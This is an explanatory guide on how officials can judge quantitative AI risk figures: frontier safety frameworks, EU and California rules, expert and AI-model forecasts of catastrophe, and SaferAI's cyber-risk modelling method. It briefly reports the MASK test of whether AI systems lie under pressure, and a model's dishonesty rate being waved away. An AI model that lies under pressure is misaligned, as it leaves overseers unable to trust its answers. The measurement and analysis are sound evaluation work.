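# How non-experts should judge quantitative AI risk estimates they cannot audit

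## What risk numbers are officials given, and why can they not check them?

A quantitative AI risk estimate is a figure for how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm, and how large that harm would be. The companies that build the most capable systems publish some of these figures. Researchers and forecasters publish others, including probabilities of human extinction. The people who must act on the figures are usually other people, such as a legislator voting on a licensing bill, a civil servant reading a company's summary of the risks its own systems pose, or a regulator who may be able to keep a product off the market. Most of these officials have no statistical training, and they cannot see the data, code or assumptions behind the figures.

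Safety engineers use the word "risk" more narrowly than most people do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, which defines risk as the probability of harm to people combined with the severity of that harm. For example, a one-in-a-million chance each year that a chemical plant kills a hundred people is a risk in this sense. "This could kill thousands" gives only a severity, and "5%" means nothing without an explanation of what it is 5% of. Many of the numbers officials receive lack either a probability or a severity, and some lack both.

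### Thresholds, ratings and test scores

Most developers' figures appear in a frontier safety framework or are produced to meet the requirements of one. A framework is a developer's published policy for finding, rating and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable AI systems. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework works by setting risk thresholds in advance. When a system crosses one, the developer is supposed to examine it more closely or add safeguards.

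A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and a severity. Aviation regulators have been able to set such thresholds, for instance a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, considers this the most direct kind of limit but also the hardest to use for AI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites the lack of historical data, the prospect of failures nobody has seen before, and the difficulty of modelling how people and AI systems interact.

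It is hard to find a developer's framework that gives a complete risk threshold, with both a severity and a probability. The closest ones often give only one of the two. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from the company behind the Grok chatbot, takes the severity in its definition of catastrophic risk from California law: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material", which one reader could take to mean one in ten and another one in a million.

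A capability threshold uses what an AI system can do as a stand-in for risk, since abilities are easier to test. A typical example, from Meta's framework, is the fully automated compromise of a corporate-scale computer network that follows best security practice. The Forum would call this an "outcome-based" threshold, because Meta starts from the bad outcome and works back to the abilities that would enable it, but the developer still tests abilities. Capability thresholds are the most common kind, and some researchers think officials should act on them instead of risk estimates. The Forum cautions that these thresholds may not account for how people will actually use a system. The same ability is more dangerous in a free public product than in one that few people can access.

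Some risk estimates are verbal ratings. In its December 2025 framework, xAI concluded that its models "generally pose an acceptable risk" for nuclear and radiological weapons. Its reasons were that it was reasonably confident the models had not learned secret nuclear information, and that strict controls on nuclear material would stop anyone from acting on what the models did produce. These reasons are sensible, but xAI did not state how large the remaining risk was, or how large it would have to be to become unacceptable. Other developers' risk reports, including Anthropic's, also express their conclusions in a word such as "low".

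The same xAI document had a limit that looked far more exact. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, drawn from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. An official could easily read this as "a less than 5% risk". It is a test score: the number of forbidden questions answered, divided by the number asked. To get from there to a probability of harm, somebody has to supply at least two more numbers, which are how many people will try to build a weapon with the system's help and how much uplift an answer gives them. (Uplift is the amount by which access to an AI system raises a person's chance of causing a given harm.) In the crudest possible version,

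expected attacks per year = people who try × share who get an answer × uplift.

In an invented example with 10 people trying and an uplift of one in a thousand, a 5% answer rate yields 0.0005 extra attacks a year, or one every 2,000 years. With 1,000 people and an uplift of one in a hundred, the same answer rate yields one every two years. Neither calculation accounts for determined people rephrasing refused questions, or for how many people each attack would kill.

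xAI had a second limit of this type, a "dishonesty rate" below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, which compares a system's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called both limits "near-meaningless", and complained that xAI had waved away the MASK result of one model because it was meant for coding, although the limit as written had no such exception. "Near-meaningless" is a little harsh. A refusal score can show whether one version of a system is worse than the last on the same questions. It also depends heavily on which questions: in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the rate at which the system went along with harmful requests was 0.00 in ordinary chat and 0.30 on a test in which it acts as an agent. Neither figure is the risk from Grok.

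xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June 2026, drops the 1-in-20 limit and sets no numerical limit in its place. xAI now promises to keep risks "within acceptable levels" and mentions "risk tiers" without listing them.

### What the rules require

Two sets of rules now rely on these frameworks. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its chapter on severe dangers, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to model how each "systemic risk" they identify would cause harm (Measure 3.3), then estimate the probability and severity of that harm (Measure 3.4).

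The Code leaves developers almost entirely free to choose how they estimate risk. It requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" but does not name any. The estimate may be purely verbal. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a table entry reading "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Measure 4.1 then requires developers to sort their systems into measurable tiers, which they must define by capabilities and may supplement with risk estimates. Developers must justify why staying within their tiers keeps the risk acceptable, with an "appropriate" safety margin, but they choose the acceptable level themselves.

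There is a decent argument for leaving the estimation method open, because nobody had a settled one in 2025, as the Code's drafters acknowledged, and a method fixed in law that year might have been obsolete by the next. But a developer can meet the Code's wording by repeating it. In its June 2026 framework, xAI promises to estimate probability and severity "using state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", which is almost word for word the Code's phrase and doesn't tell officials how xAI arrives at an estimate. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or order a recall, so the Commission should be able to ask developers for their methods from then.

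California's law requires less. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than a set amount of computation must publish a framework and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this covers about five to eight companies. Each must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. The law does not require anyone to calculate a probability and, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, "does not prescribe any particular standards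 for these disclosures".

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing covered audits after that. OpenAI supported both laws, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them as a California-only regime that would get ahead of national and international standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a "covered AI audit" is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that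 a company followed its own procedure for producing a risk rating without judging whether the rating is right.

Congress may yet override some of this. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June 2026 House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would suspend state AI laws for three years. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also displace state laws but would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Officials with that power would need a way to decide which models are unsafe, and the first document they received would probably be the developer's own assessment.

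### How much the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed study of what the frameworks commit companies to. It scores all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, with equal weight given to each of the four groups. Scores run from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and two further researchers reviewed the first scorers' work.

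Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could score much higher by adopting practices already in use.

Even the best practice fell furthest short in risk analysis, the part that should produce the numbers. The median score there was 17%, the highest was OpenAI's 28%, and a company that combined the best practices of all the others would have scored only 39%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. None published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, which any calculation would need. The usual problem for officials is therefore that there is no calculation to check, however much access they have.

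SaferAI's percentages also call for caution. They measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a thin document scores lower than a careless one with a full document. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational. SaferAI also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third, to write its framework. Rankings also depend on the criteria chosen. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts things like safety research, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. However, SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a reader who doubts one can look it up and disagree. Most developers offer less support for their own ratings.

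Several companies have revised their frameworks since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newer versions are more complete but "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority".

### Why officials cannot audit the numbers

Here, an audit means redoing or inspecting a calculation with access to its data, code and assumptions. When a calculation does exist, an official who tries to audit it soon has difficulty.

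Much of the material is secret, sometimes for good reason. A list of questions about pathogens that a chatbot must never answer is itself hazardous, and it stops working as a test once developers can train on it. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. The summaries of internal risks that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Officials therefore have little room to ask a university statistician for a second opinion. The EU's AI Office is better placed, since signatories of the Code must give it their frameworks unredacted.

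Someone has to read these documents, however, and the independent experts whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the Code warned on the day it was published that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with pay and hiring practices closer to those of Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits from the leading developers.

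Officials also have little time to check the numbers. A developer can finalise its framework two weeks before putting a model on the European market and then take five business days to submit it, which leaves the AI Office about a week to review it before release. In California, a developer may publish the summary of a model's risk assessment on the same day it releases the model.

The last difficulty is that a developer typically picks the thresholds, designs the tests, runs them, rates the result and decides whether to release, and it earns money only if it releases. That does not make its decision wrong, but it gives an official reason to want an independent check inside the company. SaferAI found very little of this. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Stelling and colleagues also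 noted that companies often hedge their commitments with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". SB 53 carries fines of up to $1 million for a developer that breaks its own framework, but commitments hedged this way are hard to break.

Officials can still use a legible check, which is a test that an outsider can run by reading the published document or asking its authors a question, without redoing the calculation. Auditing the xAI limit would require the secret question set, the system as the public uses it, and the rules for deciding what counts as an answer. A legible check takes a few minutes. The official asks what the 5% is a percentage of, where the estimates of attackers and uplift are, and, after comparing the December and June frameworks, why the limit disappeared. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within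 30 days, so there should be a published answer.

Checks of this kind are mainly useful for identifying numerology, meaning a risk figure that the evidence does not constrain. The invented attack calculation above would be numerology if anyone published it as an estimate. Its 5% might come from a careful measurement, but no evidence constrains the number of attackers or the uplift, so the author could choose values that give one attack in 2,000 years or one every two years. An outsider can discover this by asking where those two inputs came from. It generally takes an audit to discover that a well-sourced figure is wrong because the tests were too easy or the code had a mistake.

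## What does a stated probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Anyone with the questions from a refusal test could count the answers, so a 5% score is easy to define. A 5% probability of catastrophe is harder to define, partly because people use the word "probability" to mean two different things.

A probability can be a long-run frequency, the share of times something happens over many similar trials. If one type of engine fails once in every 100,000 flight hours, that figure describes the engines, and two people with the same maintenance records should arrive at it independently. A probability can also be a degree of belief, which is how strongly someone expects something given what they know. The traditional way to make this precise is with a bet. Someone who gives an event a 2% chance should consider two cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens.

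A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief. AI has never killed a tenth of humanity, and nobody can rerun the century to count how often it would, so there is no frequency to measure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of doom at 10% to 20% in August 2026. According to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Hinton said that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

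Hinton's remark goes a bit far as a general rule. An epidemiologist's belief about next winter's flu rests on decades of records, and although nobody can check a single forecast of a one-off event, anyone can check whether a forecaster's many other forecasts came true about as often as stated. But the remark does help an official decide what to ask. A forecaster whose number is a belief can't say how it was measured, but should be able to say why they believe it and what would change their mind.

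### What a complete claim includes

A probability of catastrophe is usable only if readers know the event, the time span, the conditions assumed, whose belief it is and, if several people contributed, how their answers were combined. Leaving out any of these can greatly change what the number means.

The meaning of a stated probability depends most on which event it refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May–June 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median estimate from the AI experts on the panel was a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The same experts gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then. A newspaper could describe either figure as the experts' estimate of an AI disaster.

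The conditions matter too. If AI progress is slow, so that in 2030 AI is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the tenth-of-humanity catastrophe at 1% by 2050. If progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work, the figure is 5%. A forecast with no conditions attached is an average over cases like these, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. Somebody who considered only these two cases, and gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, would calculate

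0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%.

That happens to match the experts' unconditional figure, although the medians of a group don't have to add up this way.

Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to push governments to adopt protective rules before deaths reached a tenth of humanity. A low probability based on that expectation is partly a forecast of what officials will do, so officials can't safely cite it as a reason to do nothing.

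Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as reported in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). This claim is fairly close to complete because it specifies the event, the time span and whose belief it is. But it leaves out the conditions, and ">10%" covers both 11% and 90%.

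### Three published figures compared

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much better-known figure on stage in September 2025. Asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports no time span, no conditions and no definition of "badly". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. Either he counted many middling outcomes as "really, really badly" or he was speaking loosely, and the second seems more likely.

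Over the years, Amodei's description of the event has changed more than the probability he gives it. In Fortune (2023), he put the chance that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". The Blaze quoted him on the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". AI could "go wrong" in ways that leave civilisation intact, and even a collapse of civilisation might not kill everyone.

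Others have since made the 25% more definite than Amodei did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and links to the Axios article. Axios did explain p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity, so "extinction" has some basis in the question Amodei was asked, though not in his answer. Nothing in the article supports "the next few decades." Even an institute that writes forecasting questions professionally and defines its own carefully made these changes, so officials should expect worse from a briefing note and go back to the original words.

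The same post launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). On 10 September 2026, the dashboard showed a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe before 2031 and a 6% chance before 2051. The expert panel's figures were 0.3% and 2%.

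| | Amodei | Expert panel (LEAP) | AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 25% | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 |
| Event | Things go "really, really badly" | More than 10% of the people alive die within a five-year period, directly because of AI | At least 10% of humanity dies, with AI as the proximate cause |
| Conditions | None stated | None; separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress | None; separate figures for stronger and weaker AI |
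| Whose belief | One chief executive | AI experts, May–June 2026 | Four AI models, September 2026 |
| How combined | One person | Median | Unweighted median |

An official can compare the panel's estimate with AIRO's, although their definitions of catastrophe differ slightly. A famine set off by AI that killed people over 15 years, for example, might count for AIRO but not for the panel. This difference probably explains little of the gap. The AI models' probability of a catastrophe by 2050 really does seem to be about three times the experts'.

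Amodei's figure doesn't belong in the same comparison, because only he can say which outcome he meant. If he meant extinction by 2050, he disagrees with the experts by a factor of more than twelve, but he may not disagree with them at all if he meant something like mass unemployment and a few serious attacks.

### Yearly and cumulative risk

Some estimates give the risk per year and others the total risk by some date. To convert a constant yearly risk *p* into the risk over *n* years, work out the chance of getting through every year safely and subtract it from one:

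risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A risk that sounds negligible for one year can be large over a career. For example, a 1% yearly risk becomes 26% over 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). Multiplying 1% by 30 gives 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts the full risk from later years even if the catastrophe has already happened.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist said 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Over 30 years, those yearly risks amount to roughly 9% and 36%. The LEAP experts' figure for 2030 is also 0.3%, but it covers more than four years and an event that would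 kill over 800 million people. A briefing could report either estimate as "a 0.3% risk from AI" and leave out these differences.

The same arithmetic reveals an odd jump in AIRO's forecast, which gives a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. That leaves 0.46 percentage points for the 3.3 years after September 2027, or about 0.14 a year, roughly fourteen times the first-year risk. The yearly risk then doubles to nearly 0.3% between 2031 and 2050, and halves in the second half of the century. The human experts' figures are much flatter, at about 0.07% a year up to 2030 and 0.09% for the two decades after.

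There may be a good reason for AIRO's jump, such as a forecast by the AI models that far more dangerous systems will arrive in 2028. Part of the jump could also be an artefact. The 0.01% is rounded, and if the unrounded figure were between 0.005% and 0.015%, the rise would be between ninefold and 28-fold. The medians for different dates may also come from different AI models, in which case no single model forecast the jump. A reader can find the jump with a calculator and then ask the Institute to explain it.

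### Means, medians and crowds

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median (the middle answer) is 1%, and the mean (the total divided by five) is about 11%. Both correctly summarize the same five answers, so a campaigner on either side could pick the convenient one.

The median hardly changes if one person gives an extreme estimate. But an official who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should believe the mean, 11%, because there is a one-in-five chance that the person who said 50% is right. That one estimate, however, accounts for almost nine-tenths of the mean. It is best to ask for the median, the mean and the spread, and if the median and mean are far apart, to find out what the person who said 50% knows or assumes that the others don't.

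*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so neither number describes a consensus.

Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, whose answers varied far less. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The higher median doesn't contradict AIRO's 6%, because Kauk's question has no time limit and counts disempowerment even if nobody dies. Treating the answers as 241 separate opinions would be a mistake. Kauk thinks they probably echo what humans have written, including published expert polls, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys,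 experts, forecasters or the like.

AIRO's crowd is much smaller, with four models. For 2050 their forecasts run from 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median is 6%, so the middle two forecasts must average about 6%, and neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is well below them. The mean would be about 5.3%, so using it instead of the median would make little difference. The choice of models could matter more, because all four come from two companies. AIRO also uses the highest-scoring models available, so its headline figure can change when a new model replaces an old one, even if nothing has happened in the world.

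### Words in place of numbers

Many officials are given a word such as "unlikely", or the "low" in Anthropic's risk reports, and have to supply the number themselves. In 1951 Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered how much those numbers can differ. His office had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", by which Kent meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

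The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to make its probability words precise by defining them, so that "very likely" means above 90% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested these definitions on 223 volunteers, who read sentences from an IPCC report and wrote down the probability they thought the panel intended. Their answers were too close to 50%, even when they could consult the definitions, and varied with their views on climate change. Putting the numerical range beside the word in the sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning, regardless of their politics. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

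Readers understand probability words much better when the numbers appear right beside them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, gave 924 people statements that used the US intelligence agencies' official probability terms. Readers' interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time with no guide to the terms, and 66% of the time when the range followed each term in brackets. Putting the ranges in a table that readers could click on, or in a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, brought no substantial improvement. A risk report that defines "low" in an appendix will probably be understood little better than one that doesn't define it.

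*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to approve risky actions, and more willing to wait for information, than those who read probabilities in words. This contradicts the common objection that numbers give officials false confidence. Numbers did increase overconfidence when the professionals had to produce the estimates themselves, which is a reason to worry more about overconfidence among writers of risk reports than among their readers.

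Readers find it hard to combine several percentages. Natural frequencies, which are counts of cases out of a stated total, make this easier. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students problems such as working out the chance of cancer after a positive test. The students solved 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated as counts. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled two decades of such experiments and found a smaller benefit, with most people failing in either format (about 4% succeeded with percentages and 24% with counts).

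Those experiments involved diseases and tests, where the counts refer to real patients. Possible futures can't be counted that way, so "twenty out of every 1,000 futures" can make a belief look like a measurement. Counts work better for yearly risks. At the biosecurity specialists' baseline, a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths would occur in about three of every 1,000 years, and with the more capable AI models it would occur in about 15.

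## How is a quantitative AI risk model built?

The biosecurity specialists' 0.3% a year came from asking people what they believed. The alternative is to calculate a figure with a risk model, which is the chain of steps, inputs and arithmetic that turns evidence and judgement into a risk estimate. "Model" here never means the AI system. Most risk models for AI misuse mainly multiply numbers together, so a small invented example comes first.

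Suppose 200 groups might want to carry out some kind of attack. Each has a 5% chance of attempting it in a given year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. Then

200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful attacks a year,

or one every five years. Now suppose a new AI system doubles all three factors, so that 400 groups each have a 10% chance of trying and a 4% chance of succeeding. The result is 1.6 attacks a year, which is eight times as many, although no single change looks dramatic. This is a good reason to model the whole path to harm instead of looking at one test score at a time.

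Errors multiply in the same way. If the analyst set each of the three factors at a third of its true value, the true figure is 27 times higher, at 5.4 attacks a year. If each was three times too high, the true figure is one attack every 135 years. Errors often partly cancel out. If each factor were independently as likely to be too high as too low, all three would err in the same direction only one time in four. But one analyst usually picks all the numbers, and someone who is alarmed about AI, or relaxed about it, may err in the same direction on every one.

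SaferAI found almost no calculations in the companies' frameworks and has tried to show what such a calculation would look like. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method is meant to produce claims such as "there is an X% chance that these attacks do more than $Y of damage a year".

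### Choosing scenarios and splitting them up

The first step is to decide which attacks to model. SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and method, which can easily produce more than 500 combinations, and narrowed these to nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts. The nine range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. The selection relied on judgement informed by history, favouring attacks that have been common in the past and dropping unrealistic or near-identical ones.

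SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios is therefore weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, and adding up the nine risks doesn't give the total risk from AI-assisted hacking.

In the second step, SaferAI splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. It then divides the chance of success into up to 14 stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. Safety engineers do something similar with fault trees and event trees, diagrams of how an accident can happen. The model has no numbers yet, but the modeller's judgement about its structure already affects the answer.

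For example, suppose an attacker can get past a stage by either of two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. A modeller who thinks of only one route will estimate 10%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which uses a similar product for biological attacks, warns that representing several interchangeable routes as a single small factor understates the chance of success. SaferAI's models can represent alternative routes within a stage but leave out alternative paths for the attack as a whole.

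Deciding how finely to split the stages is also hard. Murray and colleagues argue that experts find narrow questions easier, and that narrow stages are easier to match with tests of what AI can do. But with each split, the modeller has to pick particular pathways and miss others. Two experts asked about the same narrow stage may also picture different attacks, so their combined answers may describe an attack neither had in mind.

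The obvious alternative is to ask cybersecurity experts directly for the total yearly damage. They could allow for effects that simple multiplication leaves out, such as criminals crowding into a type of crime once it becomes profitable, or victims spending more on defence. Their answer might well be more accurate, but an official would find it harder to see where it came from or which part of it another expert disputes. SaferAI's researchers would like to compare both methods on the same attack, but have lacked the money and the experts' time.

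### Estimating the risk without AI

The third step is a baseline, the level of risk if attackers got no real help from AI. Data matter more here than anywhere else in the method, because criminals were attacking companies long before chatbots existed. SaferAI published one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by gangs of about ten people. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment.)

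| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack, counting victims who pay nothing | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

SaferAI puts the chance that an attempt succeeds at 6.4%. No stage of the attack has less than a 50% chance of success, but the gang has to get through all of them. Multiplying the most likely values gives

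10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The figure of ten gangs combines data and judgement. SaferAI started from a report that one leading ransomware operation had 193 affiliates (gangs or individuals who carry out attacks using its software) at its peak. From this it assumed that the three biggest operations have 150 each and five others have 50 each, which makes 700. It then assumed that about a third of these are ten-person gangs, and rounded down to 200. It estimated that 40% of those gangs attack companies of the right size, 40% of the remainder use the right kind of extortion, and 29% of those left get in by the right method, which leaves about ten. Some of these percentages come from industry surveys, and others are assumptions introduced with the words "let's assume". With one gang instead of ten, the total would be $10 million a year, and with 40 it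 would be $410 million.

SaferAI chose the number of attempts in a similar way. It estimated that a gang could manage at most 150 a year, while a comparison with past attacks suggested 350. It settled on 200, which is above its own estimated maximum. There may be a good explanation, and outsiders can ask for it because the working is public.

SaferAI also checked the result against outside data. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the ones in the model, the industry would collect roughly $600 million a year in ransoms, which is encouragingly close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model. The rest is recovery costs, which this comparison doesn't test. The recovery figures come from a security company's survey that asked firms about their most significant attack, so they may be too high.

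One expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review catches errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. More developers should test their own reviewers this way. But this test covered only one reviewer and three false numbers, and an expert who notices an invented figure may still accept a plausible one that is wrong by a factor of two.

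### Getting from test scores to uplift

The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurable properties of an AI system that might be relevant to the factors. SaferAI considered more than 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and chose Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for finding. Someone still has to decide what the scores imply.

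SaferAI's method requires a single "hardest task the AI can solve", but an AI system can solve a hard task and fail easier ones. The best BountyBench performer that SaferAI knew of, a version of OpenAI's o3, had solved five tasks. SaferAI had ranked the 47 tasks from easiest to hardest with AI help, and these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. SaferAI added up the ranks and applied a conversion rule, under which o3 counted as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The rule is reasonable, but o3 had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three harder ones.

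A bigger problem is that SaferAI had to tie every factor it adjusted for AI to one of these two benchmarks, including factors that have little to do with hacking puzzles. It tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because Cybench has cryptography tasks and good encryption might give a criminal more leverage. In the same table, Murray and colleagues concede that ransom size probably isn't closely related to either benchmark. SaferAI's researchers have since said that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the approach, and they are working on adding other evidence, such as more realistic exercises and records of incidents.

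The fifth step turns the indicators into uplift. Every number in this step comes from judgement, because no data link a benchmark score to a change in real attacks. SaferAI used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. It asked them questions of roughly this form: if this task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, and the gang has full access to that system, what is the chance that the gang gets through this stage?

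The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability for each, so every expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, the expert's confidence in that range, and a reason. The experts then discussed their answers in a session led by skilled forecasters and estimated everything again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One of the most disputed questions was whether an AI that is excellent at coding would also be better at negotiating a ransom.

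Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. With only nine experts, a couple of careless answers can matter.

The whole process can take experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario, so SaferAI used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, it asked an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score also set the level for "current AI" in these eight scenarios.

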